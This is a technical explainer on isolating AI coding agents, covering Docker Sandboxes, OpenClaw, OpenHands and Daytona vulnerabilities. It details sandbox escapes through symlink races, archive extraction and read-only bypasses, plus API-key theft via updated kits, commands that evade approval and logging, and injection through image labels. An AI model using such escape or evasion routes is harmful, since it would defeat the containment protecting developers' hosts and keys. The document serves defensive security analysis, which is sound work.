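A caller's real authority is everything it can get the daemon to do, which may go beyond the intended operations listed in the API's documentation. Undocumented fields, careless handling of text and other interfaces to the same process can all extend that authority.

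In February 2026, the command-line client for Docker Sandboxes ran only six approved agents. The local API underneath had no such limit, and Rivet used it to create a virtual machine and run its own image in it. The container stayed inside the virtual machine, so the host was in little danger, but the client's documentation poorly described what the API allowed. By July, the *sbx go sdk* listed ten fields that the daemon accepted in a create request but Docker's client could not send, including environment variables, credential values and the rule for when to download an image.

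OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has an endpoint that compares versions of a file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33718* (2026) reports that this endpoint passed the file path from the request into a shell command without sanitizing it. Any logged-in attacker could use the path to run arbitrary commands in the agent's sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 7.6 and affected all versions before 1.5.0.

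OpenHands users can already tell the agent to run commands, but GitLab says the flaw still matters because it "bypasses the normal channels". An operator may log the agent's commands or require approval for some of them, and a command hidden in a file comparison would avoid both. The operator might also give a code-review tool a token that only permits it to view changes, and the flaw could let that tool run commands too. Limiting what each token permits, as recommended for control APIs, works only if an operation does no more than its name suggests.

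Docker fixed two related weaknesses in November 2026. Since version 0.53.0 of Docker Sandboxes, a kit's install command can be a list of arguments that the platform passes on without shell interpretation. Version 0.54.0 changed the generated SSH configuration file because a crafted host or user name could run shell commands with older SSH clients. Users have to regenerate the file after upgrading to be protected.

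An empty value can also widen a request. Before version 0.51.0, a network policy command with an empty sandbox name applied its change to every sandbox. A script with an unset variable could therefore have opened a destination to all of a developer's projects instead of just the intended one. The command now rejects an empty name.

### OpenClaw and the limits of a list of forbidden values

Besides allowing the unchecked bind mounts described earlier, OpenClaw's flaw, CVE-2026-27002, let sandbox settings put a container on the host's network and turn off two security profiles, seccomp and AppArmor, according to OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026). Seccomp limits the requests a process may make to the kernel, and AppArmor limits the files and privileges it may use. An operator could trigger the flaw by pasting in an untrusted configuration, even without a malicious plugin.

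The flaw has a severity score of 7.7. NVD's *CVE-2026-27002 Detail* lists its weakness type as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits a program that lets anyone who writes its settings use its access.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.15 introduced three checks. It refuses dangerous settings when it builds the create request, rejects host networking and disabled profiles when it validates the configuration file, and reports dangerous settings to the operator in its security audit. The first check matters most because it covers settings from every source.

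The network check refused only the value `host`, according to OSV's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026). Docker also has a mode in which a container joins another container's network, and OpenClaw still passed on the value for that mode. A sandbox could then reach services meant only for the other container. Version 2026.2.24 fixed this.

OSV scores the second flaw 9.0 under one version of the standard scoring system and 6.9 under the next. The lower score seems more reasonable because an attacker had to influence settings that only a trusted operator should control, and the damage depended on what the other container could reach.

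The advisory recommends a strict list of permitted network modes. Docker treats any value other than its standard modes as the name of a custom network, so a list of forbidden values can never be complete. A list that permits only `none` and `bridge` would have prevented both problems, even before anyone knew about the second.

### Names in place of paths

A control API can go further and stop accepting paths and Engine options. The client instead sends the name of a resource that the server has already defined, and the daemon looks up the details.

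According to Daytona's documentation, a create request can specify either a snapshot, which is a stored environment such as `daytona-small`, or the address of an image. The image can come from any publisher, but it must be public and have a specific tag or a digest (a checksum of its contents). Daytona rejects non-specific tags such as `latest`, presumably because the images they refer to change over time.

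Dana's request would change as follows if her platform used names throughout.

| Part of the request | Free-form version | Named version | Requests that the client can no longer make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | `/home/dana/shop`, read-write | `shop` | Mounts of system directories, other users' files or the Docker socket |
| Test data | `/home/dana/test-data`, read-only | `checkout-data` | A writable mount of data that the server defines as read-only |
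| Image | Any image address | The image that `web-app` specifies | Images from publishers the operator has not approved |
| Engine options | Any option the Engine accepts | None | Privileged mode, added capabilities, devices and host networking |

When a launch request can only name a preset, the daemon does not need to check whether a path supplied by the client is dangerous, because the request has no field for a path. The preset's author can still set dangerous options, which the client can no longer do.

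Names are less convenient than free-form paths because Dana would have to register each project before using it, while many local tools start in whatever directory the developer has open. The benefit of names also depends on how much more authority the daemon has than its caller. Docker's sandboxd runs under the developer's own account, so a free-form path from that developer's client gives access to little that the developer could not already open. With a root Engine, the same path field gives access to the whole machine. In both cases, the field is dangerous if it can be set by a caller that should have less access than the developer, such as code inside a sandbox.

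A platform that needs free-form paths can restrict them to a few parent directories. The daemon must resolve each path fully before comparing it with the allowed directories, and symbolic links inside a shared directory can still complicate the check.

The daemon has to check which callers may use each named resource, and a sandbox must not be able to define new ones. The daemon also has to distinguish a resource's name from its identity. Before version 0.53.0, a user of Docker Sandboxes could confirm the removal of one sandbox but delete another that had since taken its name. A permanent identifier prevents this because a later sandbox cannot inherit it.

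A name also gives no protection if the server builds a path from it, as Daytona did with storage volumes. A user attaches a volume to a sandbox by giving the volume's identifier or name. Daytona's API forwarded that text to the runner, which used it to build the host path for a bind mount. OSV's *CVE-2026-54319* (2026) explains that the runner did not confine the resulting path to the volume's base directory, so text containing path elements could in principle have pointed the mount elsewhere on the host.

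OSV's headline describes access to other customers' data and an escape to the host, but Daytona maintains in its advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50824* (2026), that the flaw was "not exploitable in any released version". The API looked up each volume reference in a database before passing it to the runner. The database's identifier column accepted only UUIDs, a fixed format of letters and digits, so text with path elements failed the lookup and the request ended before the runner built any mount. When Daytona tried to reproduce the attack on a released build, it got only a validation error.

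If the attack had worked, an authenticated user could have read and changed other customers' volumes, since every account on the runner had access to the mounted data. The severity score of 4.2 reflects Daytona's conclusion that the attack did not work. Daytona's explanation is specific enough to be credible, although it comes from the vendor. It also means that the runner's safety depended on the type of a database column, which a programmer could have changed for an unrelated reason, such as making lookups by name easier.

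Version 0.186.0 removed this dependence in two places. The API now replaces every volume reference with the volume's UUID before sending it to the runner. The runner rejects anything that is not a UUID and keeps the mount inside the base directory, so it no longer relies on the API to send a safe reference. Vulnerability scanners will probably still flag every older version, because OSV lists them all as affected.

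### Access to Docker from inside the sandbox

Dana's agent may need Docker itself, for example to build the shop's image or start a test database. Platforms can provide this in four ways.

| Arrangement | Engine that the agent uses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted host socket | The host's Engine | All host files and every container on the host, including other sandboxes |
| Filtered socket | The host's Engine, through a proxy that forwards selected requests | Whatever the filter allows. Unrestricted create requests expose as much as the socket itself. |
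| Nested engine | A second Engine inside a privileged container | The host, because the outer container is privileged and shares the host's kernel |
| Separate engine in a microVM | An Engine inside the sandbox's own virtual machine | That virtual machine, and any host directories and services shared with it |

Mounting the host socket is the simplest arrangement and the least safe, since it gives the agent the same power over the Engine as the control daemon. Docker recommends it only for trusted tools. A coding tool that confines its agent's processes without a container has the same weakness if the agent can reach a Docker daemon on the host. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports sandbox escapes that involved host components outside the sandbox.

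A filtered socket can be reasonable for a narrow task, such as reading a container's status, but a good filter is harder to build when the agent needs to create containers. A request to create a harmless test database goes to the same address as one that mounts the host's disk, and only the request body differs. The filter therefore has to read the body and permit only known fields and values, which amounts to writing a second control daemon.

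Even read-only access can leak secrets. The Engine responds to an inspection request by returning the container's full configuration, including its environment variables, so an agent in one sandbox could read the `DATABASE_URL` of another.

A nested Docker Engine keeps the agent's images and containers apart from the host's, which is useful in automated build pipelines. However, the usual way to run one requires a privileged outer container, which removes most of the restrictions that separate the agent from the host's kernel.

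A separate engine inside a microVM avoids that exchange. The agent can start privileged containers there, and "full access to the host" then means access to the virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes uses this design. Railway, a cloud hosting company, also gives each sandbox its own Docker daemon, according to its *Changelog #0294* (June 2026), which announced the feature as an early release. A private engine protects the host only as well as the barrier around it does, so it is little evidence of a platform's security when the barrier is unknown.

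The main drawback is higher disk and memory use. Sandboxes in Docker's product do not share images or layers, so two projects that need the same database image each store a copy. In the February version, Rivet also had to export its image from the host and load it into the virtual machine.

In this design, the agent can still edit a shared workspace and may even cause containers to run on the host, although Docker, which sells the product, describes the design as full isolation. If the developer has registered a local MCP server packaged as a container image, the server runs on the host's Docker, outside the sandbox. Dana should therefore review the server's mounts and options as carefully as the sandbox's.

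### Docker's local API since February 2026

The create request that Rivet found in February had two fields, neither of which could set an image, extra mounts, devices or privileges, so a client had little to misuse apart from the workspace path. But the reply identified a private Docker socket, which let the client do anything the Docker Engine inside the virtual machine allowed.

This interface did not last. In the forum post *Docker Sandbox COMPLETELY changed in a minor update*, a Docker Desktop user reported that an automatic update from version 4.64 to 4.67 left the product looking for a private socket that no longer existed.

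The API of the standalone program, sbx, has grown quickly from the three operations in the February version. A pre-release described in NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.29.0-rc1* gave every sandbox a permanent identifier and added network rules for individual sandboxes. By late July, the *sbx go sdk* could use the daemon's socket to run commands in a sandbox, copy files out, publish ports, read the network rules and manage stored images. Each of these operations needs its own check on what the caller may do.

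The daemon also gained a second way to receive launch requests, over SSH. NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.34.0* describes an experimental SSH service in which the user name selects a sandbox and connecting can create one. Any limit on who may create sandboxes therefore has to apply to SSH logins too. The service was on by default from version 0.37.0, according to the *sbx go sdk*.

That library's developer found no documented promise of compatibility between versions. The API's version number changed with every release, and version 0.37.0 removed the operation that clients had used to compare versions. A company that puts its own filter in front of the daemon would have to review the filter after each update, because it could let through new fields that it wasn't written to check.

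Recent releases have changed what a request can specify. Since version 0.51.0, a developer can choose where an additional workspace appears inside the sandbox, and Docker rejects locations that would hide the shared store of agent skills. Version 0.53.0 removed a privileged option, which Docker described as unsupported, from the command for running programs in a sandbox. Docker now also points developers to an API and SDK for its cloud sandboxes, where Docker runs the host.

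## Preset environments and the approvals they carry

When clients can only select a preset by name, its author chooses the mounts, ports and commands, and the developer has to decide whether to trust that author. A platform may ask for this decision only at the first launch, but the preset and the software it refers to can change later.

### What a preset can contain

Dana's `web-app` preset could take several forms. The simplest is a container image, which can include default environment variables and a command to run. These take effect inside the sandbox, but programs on the host may also read the image's labels, which are short descriptions of the image. SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* reports a critical flaw in Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant. Malicious instructions in an image's labels could pass through the assistant to an MCP gateway,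 which executed them without validation. Docker fixed the flaw in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Docker patches critical AI flaw that allowed code execution via container metadata* (2026).

In Docker Sandboxes, a template is an image built for a particular agent. It replaces the usual image but keeps the agent's configuration and launch command.

Docker's documentation of the version 2 kit format distinguishes kits that define a complete agent from mixins, which add tools or settings to an agent. A kit can specify an image, a launch command, environment variables, ports, network permissions, setup commands and the credentials it needs. It can also supply standing instructions for the agent, so the author of a malicious kit could mislead the agent without prompt injection.

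A kit cannot read arbitrary files or variables on the host, but it can add files to the workspace, overwriting any with the same names. In the default mode, the workspace is the developer's real project directory, so a kit could replace a script that the developer later runs on the host.

An environment file, `sbxenv.yaml`, selects kits and connects the sandbox to the host. According to Docker, it can set the workspace, additional mounts, published ports, credentials and MCP servers, and give the sandbox access to USB devices or the host's graphics processor. The feature is still experimental. If a user starts an environment without giving a path, the program looks for an environment file in the current directory, which may be a repository the user has just cloned from a stranger.

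The Development Container Specification is an open format that grew out of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. Its configuration file, `devcontainer.json`, is usually in the project's repository. The file can name an image or build instructions for one, and add mounts, environment variables, ports and extra arguments for Docker's run command, including privileged mode. An image can carry many of the same settings in a label, so a file that names only an image may still add mounts.

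### Commands inside the sandbox and on the host

These formats all let an author specify commands, but some run inside the sandbox and others on the host.

| Command | Where it runs | With whose rights | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit install command | Sandbox | Root by default | When the platform applies the kit |
| Kit startup command | Sandbox | The agent's account by default | At every start |
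| `initialize` in an environment file | Host | The developer's | Before the other actions of every create or run |
| `postCreate` in an environment file | Host | The developer's | After the creation of a new sandbox |
| `preRemove` in an environment file | Host | The developer's | Before the deletion of a sandbox |
| Credential command in an environment file | Host | The developer's | When the platform needs the secret |
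| Local MCP server in an environment file | Host | The developer's | Whenever the sandbox's MCP gateway starts |
| `initializeCommand` in a development container | Host | The developer's | At creation and at later starts |
| `postCreateCommand` in a development container | Container | The container user's | After creation |

A development container's `postCreateCommand` is easy to confuse with `postCreate` in Docker's environment file, but the first runs inside the container and the second runs on the host. A developer who copied a command from the first to the second while converting a project would therefore run it outside the sandbox.

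On a laptop, a host command run under the developer's account can do more damage than a kit's install command run as root inside the virtual machine, because the developer's account owns the files and keys. Docker does not pass the environment file's variables or resolved secrets to lifecycle commands, but these commands inherit the environment of the `sbx` program that starts them, including any API key the developer has set in the terminal.

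Choosing a cloud sandbox does not remove this risk, since lifecycle commands still run on the developer's machine. One option skips lifecycle and local MCP commands, which makes it safer to try an unfamiliar environment file, but credential commands still run when the sandbox needs their secrets.

### From preset to running sandbox

An environment file called `web-app` might select two kits. A launch generally involves six steps, though their order varies between platforms.

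1. **Fetch.** The platform downloads the kits and images. A reference may contain a tag or branch name, and the publisher can later attach either to different contents. Since version 0.51.0, even the names of Docker's built-in agents have pointed to published kits with the tag `latest`. Two launches from an unchanged file can therefore install different software.

2. **Resolve inheritance.** A kit can extend a parent and inherit its image, credentials, network permissions and setup commands. A child of five lines may therefore do everything that a long parent does, and a change to the parent can alter it. Since version 0.51.0, developers have been able to display a kit with its parent merged in. A parent's author can also lock fields against changes by its children, but this gives no protection against the parent itself.

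3. **Merge with the caller's options.** Dana can combine the team's file with a personal one, and the later file takes precedence. Most lists combine, so lifecycle commands from both files run. A matching entry for an additional workspace replaces the earlier entry completely, and any field that it omits returns to its default. If Dana's personal file gave a new location for the test data but left out the read-only setting, the sandbox could write to that data.

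4. **Show a plan.** Docker's plan lists changes outside the sandbox, including host commands, directories, kits, ports and the domains that may receive credentials. It omits unchanged resources that the developer has already approved. Secrets written directly in the file appear only as checksums, while host commands appear in full. However, a command may call a script, and the script's contents can change while the command stays the same.

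5. **Obtain approval.** The program records an interactive approval. If the plan contains no host commands, later launches proceed silently until the environment changes or a resource is missing. Plans with host commands need approval every time by default. For unattended launches, an override accepts the current plan without recording consent for the next one.

6. **Run.** The `initialize` commands go first and can change files that later steps use. If they create an MCP server's executable or change its resolved path, the program asks for a second approval. Declining it stops the registration but does not undo the initialisation.

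If Dana deletes a mount from `sbxenv.yaml`, the existing sandbox keeps it, because changes to workspaces, kits, ports and credentials take effect only when she recreates the sandbox. Approvals for sending credentials to particular domains are stored globally on the host, so other sandboxes can use them, and they normally remain after she removes the environment.

### CVE-2026-136998

For about eleven weeks, a flaw in these stored approvals exposed the API keys that Docker's host-side proxy adds to outgoing requests. Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, introduced a new approval model for third-party kits. Before such a kit could use a key, the developer had to approve the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and the domains that would receive the key. The program saved this decision in a record called a binding.

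The program saved the approved domains but never read them back. When a request left the sandbox, the proxy checked only that a binding existed for the service, then sent the key to whatever domain the current version of the kit specified. Peyton Kennedy writes in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that "the domains the operator approved play no part in that decision". A kit could therefore be approved with legitimate domains and then redirect the key in its next update.

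The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes Kennedy's test, which used a dummy Anthropic key and a server on the researcher's machine. Kennedy approved a kit with Anthropic's API as its only destination, then replaced it with a version that named the test server. The next sandbox started without a prompt, and the server received the key in readable form. The approval remained valid after Kennedy deleted the original sandbox.

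Kennedy also found that a changed kit could add its own server to the sandbox's permitted network destinations without asking for approval. The policy log recorded that the connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key, so a developer who checked the log after a theft would have seen only an ordinary permitted connection.

The faulty code served 13 built-in services. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration, and the evidence that the other 12 were also vulnerable is that they use the same code. Stored keys are global by default, so a thief would usually have obtained the key that every sandbox on the machine used. A stolen GitHub token could also have given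 the thief write access to the developer's repositories.

The attacker did not need access to the developer's computer. However, the developer had to have approved the service and later launched the modified kit, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), which reproduces Docker's record of the flaw. Other protections worked in Kennedy's tests. For example, a kit could not impersonate a built-in agent, and the approval prompt still defaulted to refusal. The Hacker News had found no reports of attacks by 1 December.

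Endor Labs scored the severity at 8.2 out of 10. Kennedy first gave it 9.3, then lowered the score because the attack works only if a developer downloads the malicious kit, so nobody can launch it directly over a network. Under a newer version of the scoring system, Kennedy's score is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6. They disagree on whether to count harm to the provider account behind the stolen key. The proxy exists to protect those accounts, so a score that leaves them out probably understates the flaw.

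Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and the proxy now enforces the approved destinations. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Because the log does not show such activity, anyone who ran updated third-party kits during those eleven weeks has reason to replace their keys anyway.

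According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a kit that requests additional domains now triggers a new prompt. API keys and OAuth tokens, which a service issues after a browser sign-in, have separate lists of approved domains. Approvals are still recorded by service, with no documented entry for the kit or its version, so a different kit that needs the same key for the same domains can apparently use the earlier approval. Kits that Docker ships with the product need no separate approval.

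### Defences and their limits

**Pinning** a preset means identifying it by digest instead of by tag, which fixes its exact contents. A Git commit identifier works similarly. Even before Docker's fix, an attacker could not have replaced a kit under the same reference if the developer had pinned it by digest. Faisal relays Endor Labs' advice that repeated launches from a changeable tag, branch or folder should prompt a review.

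A pinned kit can still install different software over time, because its digest does not cover what its install commands download. In one example in Docker's documentation, the argument for a tool's version defaults to `latest`. The mixin in Docker's *kit examples* is safer in this respect because it specifies a version of Claude Code. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version and updates the reference.

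Signatures show who published a kit. According to Docker's *sbx kit sign*, an author can sign with a private key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity. Signing helps if an attacker takes over the registry account but cannot sign as the author. It would not have stopped the attack Kennedy described, because the kit's own author published the malicious update and could have signed it with a valid signature.

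Whoever checks a signature also needs to know whose signature to expect. Docker records a kit's source commit and image in a provenance statement. An unsigned statement proves little because anyone allowed to upload to the repository could have written it, so *sbx kit provenance* marks it as unsigned. The commands for signing, verification and provenance are all experimental.

**Allowlists of sources** reject kits from unapproved places. The default list filters out very little because it includes Docker Hub, where anyone can publish. Entries can be narrower, as in Docker's GitHub example, which admits only repositories that belong to Docker's own organisation. Setting a new list replaces the old one, so a developer who tries to add one source may accidentally remove another. This is inconvenient but safe, because kits from the removed source are rejected.

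Companies can also limit which network destinations a kit can reach. According to Docker, when an organisation's network policy is active, only the organisation's rules can grant access. If a kit added an attacker's server to its permitted destinations, it should still be unable to reach that server. The feature needs a separate paid subscription, so Dana probably does not have it.

**Approval tied to content and destination** addresses the cause of CVE-2026-136998 more directly. The platform would calculate a digest of the complete preset after resolving inheritance and merging options, store it with the approval, and check it again immediately before use. For credentials, the approval would also name the kit, the service and each permitted domain, and the proxy would check these on every request. A malicious kit can still misuse the key at an approved destination, for example by deleting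 repositories through GitHub's API.

Docker's host-command approval for a local MCP server fixes the location of the executable but not its contents or the scripts it loads. Docker therefore advises users to keep these files outside directories that the sandbox can write to.

**Keeping environment files away from the agent** matters because an agent that can edit the file can change the commands that the next launch runs on the host. Docker recommends placing the file beside the project, outside every mounted directory. If it has to be in the workspace, the top level is the best place, because the program mounts it there as read-only by default. In a subdirectory, the agent could replace the file by replacing the whole directory. Development-container files are harder to protect because the agent can normally write to the repository that contains them.

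The scripts need the same care as the file. One of Docker's examples downloads a project into `web-app` and later runs a script from that directory on the host. If `web-app` is also the writable workspace, the agent can edit the script, and the host will run the new version when the developer next creates the sandbox, even though the plan would show the same command as before. Docker avoids a similar problem with credential commands by running them from a new temporary directory, so a relative path does not resolve to a file in the project.

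### How often to ask

Presets save developers a lot of repeated work, because a new sandbox is empty and the agent soon needs programming languages, company tools and access to package registries. Docker's *Empty sandboxes break developer experience* presents kits as the solution, and its author, who works on the product, uses them daily. Presets can also improve security, because a team can review one file with narrow mounts and use it everywhere, whereas developers who assemble their own environments in a hurry may share a whole home directory to get things working.

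The sandbox also changes which prompts developers see. According to Docker's older documentation, the built-in Claude kit starts Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, so the few prompts at launch matter more. A kit can turn the agent's own prompts back on.

By default, Docker asks about host commands at every launch, which may not protect users very well. Someone who starts the same environment ten times a day will probably stop reading the commands. Users are more likely to notice a prompt that appears only after a change and marks the difference. Docker has a setting that remembers host commands until they change, and it would be a better default if it also detected changes to the scripts those commands run.

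Even prompts triggered only by changes can be unnecessary. Version 0.54.0 of Docker Sandboxes strengthened the digests used in some permission checks, and Docker warned that users might have to confirm existing kit permissions again. Formatting changes and routine version updates would also trigger prompts if the platform compared whole files. The platform could reduce these interruptions by asking only about changes that widen access, such as a new domain, mount or host command, and logging the rest.

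Automated systems cannot rely on approval prompts. Docker's default for credentials is sensible. If nobody has approved their use, the sandbox starts without them, and the operator can write the approval in advance. For environment plans, Docker tells operators to use the override at every unattended launch. The override accepts whatever the file contains at the time, including new host commands, so someone has to review each change to the file when it is proposed.

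## Directories shared between host and sandbox

Once Dana approves the launch, the agent can edit the checkout page in `/home/dana/shop`. Each edit lets code that Dana has no reason to trust change a file on the host. Whether the edits stay inside the project depends on how the platform passes them to the host and which program resolves the file paths.

### How a file operation reaches the host

On a platform that wraps ordinary Docker, a bind mount makes the host directory available in the container's file tree without copying it. When the agent opens `checkout.js`, the kernel shared by host and container follows the path from the container's top-level directory to the same file that Dana's editor has open. No path in the container leads from the workspace up to the rest of Dana's home directory.

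A microVM has its own kernel, which cannot open host files directly, so Docker Sandboxes uses virtio-fs to share host directories with it. The kernel inside the sandbox sends each file operation, such as looking up a name in a directory or writing to a file, as a request to a file server on the host. The server carries out the request with its own permissions.

The sandbox's kernel normally resolves a path itself, sending the server one name at a time. The server has to track which host file each message refers to, either by keeping the file open or by storing its path and reopening it later. If it stores the path, the host has to resolve it again, and code in the sandbox may have rearranged the directories in the meantime.

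Other host programs use the shared directory, including the platform's copy command, Git and Dana's editor. They resolve paths on the host, usually with Dana's permissions.

### Links and the gap between check and use

A symbolic link is a small file that contains a path. When a program opens the link, the kernel follows that path, which can lead anywhere. The destination also depends on where the program runs. If a link in the workspace contains `/etc/hosts`, a process in the sandbox opens the sandbox's `/etc/hosts`, but a program on the host opens the host's.

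A hard link is a second name for an existing file. It contains no path, so a program that opens it sees an ordinary file. Docker warns that direct mounts control access by path, so any hard link in the workspace lets the agent read and change the outside file it refers to. Docker's file access policies don't prevent this. The agent normally can't create such a link, because it would first need access to the outside file, but the developer's tools may already have created one. For example, the JavaScript package manager pnpm can hard-link a project's packages to a store that other projects also use.

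Host programs often try to stay inside a directory by checking each path before using it. If the directory is `/home/dana/shop`, the simplest check accepts any path that begins with that text. It would also accept `/home/dana/shop-backup`, a weakness of prefix checks that Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes. The check also misses symbolic links that lead outside the directory, because their destinations do not appear in the path.

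A better check resolves every link and then compares the result. However, checking the path and using it are still separate steps, and the sandbox keeps running between them. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the following example, a host program tries to save a file as `/home/dana/shop/out/report.txt`.

| Time | What happens | Where `/home/dana/shop/out` leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host program resolves the path and approves it | A directory in the project |
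| 2 | Code in the sandbox replaces `out` with a symbolic link | A directory elsewhere on the host |
| 3 | The host program opens the approved path and writes the file | The directory elsewhere on the host |

The path's text is the same at all three times, so a check of the text alone would pass each time. A second full check just before the write would shorten the gap between check and write but not eliminate it.

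### Working from an open directory

To close the gap, the program opens `/home/dana/shop` once and keeps the handle, which refers to the directory itself instead of its name. It then opens `out/report.txt` relative to that handle, using a function that checks each part of the path as it opens it and rejects any link leading outside the directory. If the sandbox changes `out` at time 2, the operation at time 3 fails. Linux has an option for this, and the Go programming language, which Docker Engine uses, added a similar feature, `os.Root`, in version 1.24.

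A flaw in Docker Engine's copy command let a process in a container cause empty files or directories to be created anywhere on the host. Docker's *CVE-2026-41568* explains that when someone copied files into a running container with a volume, the Engine resolved the volume's location in the container and then created any missing file or directory there. The process could change the path between these steps, and the Engine, running as root, would create the file or directory at the new location. The process could not read or alter existing files this way, but a misplaced empty file can block logins or stop Docker from restarting. The flaw has a severity score of 6.1. A more careful check before creation would not have helped, because the path could still change after the check. The fix creates the file or directory through `os.Root`.

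Working from an open directory doesn't protect against hard links, because a hard-linked file really is inside the directory.

The gap between check and use can also last for days, because a sandbox may restart long after the developer approved its mounts, and by then a saved path may lead somewhere else. Since version 0.53.0, Docker Sandboxes has compared mounts with their original sources at restart. Since version 0.54.0, startup has refused a saved mount whose source now resolves to a different directory. The developer then has to remove the mount and add the intended directory again.

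### Five flaws at the boundary

Between August and November 2026, Docker published records of five flaws in how Docker Sandboxes limited file access to the intended directories. The scores are those listed by stack.watch.

| Flaw | Component | What hostile code in the sandbox could do | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-77179 | File server on macOS | Read and change host files outside the workspace | 9.4 | 0.42.0 |
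| CVE-2026-79994 | Socket relay | Connect to host sockets outside the workspace | 8.7 | 0.42.0 |
| CVE-2026-103916 | Copy command | Redirect a user's copy to or from other host paths | 8.4 | Apparently 0.51.0 |
| CVE-2026-17106 | Archive extraction | Write outside the destination when a user copies files out | 7.1 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-18171 | Read-only mounts | Write to a host directory attached as read-only | 5.7 | Not stated |

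The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-77179, was in the virtio-fs file server. On Unix systems, a program can keep using an open file after deleting its name. When the macOS server had to reopen such a file, it used a stored path and followed any symbolic links in it. Code in the sandbox could replace a parent directory with a link to reach any host file available to the account that ran the virtual machine. It could potentially also run code on the host.

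Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) lists versions from 0.28.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.0 as affected. The attack needed no user action, which helps explain the high score. The microVM's separate kernel gave no protection because the flaw was in a host program that served the sandbox's requests.

CVE-2026-79994 followed the timeline above almost exactly. Docker Sandboxes has a relay that lets programs in the sandbox connect to Unix sockets in the shared workspace. The relay checked that a socket was in an authorised workspace, then connected by path. If the sandbox changed a directory between the check and the connection, the relay could connect to any socket on the host that it had permission to open. The damage depended on the service behind the socket. On a machine where Dana's account can open the Docker socket, connecting to that socket could have given the sandbox control of the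 host's Engine.

CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes*, a notice from the Czech academic network, gives 0.37.0 as the first version with the relay flaw. It lists 0.42.0 both as an affected version and as the version with the fix, which is probably a mistake.

Docker released version 0.42.0 on 7 September, eight days before it published the two records. According to the Japanese news site Security NEXT, Docker told users who could not update to use clone mode and add no writable host mounts. This advice makes sense for both flaws, because the sandbox needed write access to a shared directory to replace part of a path. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported no exploitation of either flaw.

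### Copying files across the boundary

A developer who shares no writable directory might still copy files out of the sandbox, such as test results or a finished build. The copy command runs on the host with the developer's permissions, and hostile code in the sandbox can plant files designed to exploit the command when someone runs it.

CVE-2026-17106 affected the copy commands in both Docker and Docker Sandboxes. The flaw was in go-archive, a shared library for packing and unpacking archives. When a user copies files out of a container, Docker Engine reads the container's live file system and packs the files into an archive. The Docker client then unpacks the archive on the user's machine.

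Imperva, a security company, found one weakness in the Engine and another in the client. Processes in the container could change files while the Engine was reading them, which produced an archive that described the same path in two incompatible ways. The client should have rejected this archive, but it checked one version of a symbolic link's target and then created the link with another. It could then write later files in the archive through that link to locations outside the destination.

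An attacker could therefore create or overwrite any file that the user running the copy could write. On a Mac, this included files that run when the user opens a terminal. On Linux, a copy run as root could replace system programs, and Imperva showed that this led to code running as root. The Mac attack worked even though Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, because the client unpacks the archive on the Mac itself. Someone collecting evidence from a suspicious container could have triggered the attack.

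Imperva reported the flaw on 11 April 2026. Docker shipped the first fix on 30 July, but the stricter extraction code broke other functions that follow-up releases had to repair. Imperva recommends version 29.7.2 or later of Docker Engine and its client. Docker fixed the copy command in Docker Sandboxes on 6 August and released the Docker Desktop fix on 10 August. Stopping a container before copying from it prevents the changes during packing, but a safe extractor is still necessary because an archive can be malicious from the start.

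Three months later, Docker disclosed another flaw in the Docker Sandboxes copy command, CVE-2026-103916. If the sandbox had turned a host path inside a shared workspace into a symbolic link, a copy into the sandbox could read a file elsewhere on the host, and a copy out could write to one. The CVE record appeared on 3 November, the same day Docker released version 0.51.0. The release notes describe a change that stops links in mounted directories from redirecting a copy to other host paths. They do not include the CVE number, but the description and date match. The same change blocks escapes through substituted drives on Windows.

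Fixing the archive library did not fix the second flaw, because the copy command also has to resolve the host path that the user supplies. Any host program that works in a directory the agent can write to needs similar care. For example, version 0.54.0 changed how the diagnostic tool names its output files, because an existing link in the workspace could have made the tool overwrite another host file.

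### Read-only at one layer

Dana's launch request includes `/home/dana/test-data` as a read-only mount. In a microVM, the host's file server exports the directory to the virtual machine, and a bind mount inside the virtual machine makes it visible to the agent's container. Either the file server or the bind mount can block writes.

When a user attached a directory to a sandbox as read-only at runtime, Docker Sandboxes applied that restriction only to the bind mount inside the virtual machine. MITRE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), explains that the file server's permission did not specify read-only or read-write access, so the directory remained writable at another path. Unprivileged code in the sandbox could work out that path and change the host's files. A user who tested the visible location would have seen the expected error and no sign of the writable path.

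The flaw received a moderate score of 5.7 because it let code modify data but not read anything new. The damage might be small for test data, but it would be greater if a developer had shared a directory of scripts and relied on the read-only setting to keep them unchanged.

MITRE's record lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. The range may end at 0.38.0 only because that was the latest release when Docker published the record on 12 August, so 0.39.0 may also be affected. The notes for 0.39.0, released a week later, don't mention the flaw.

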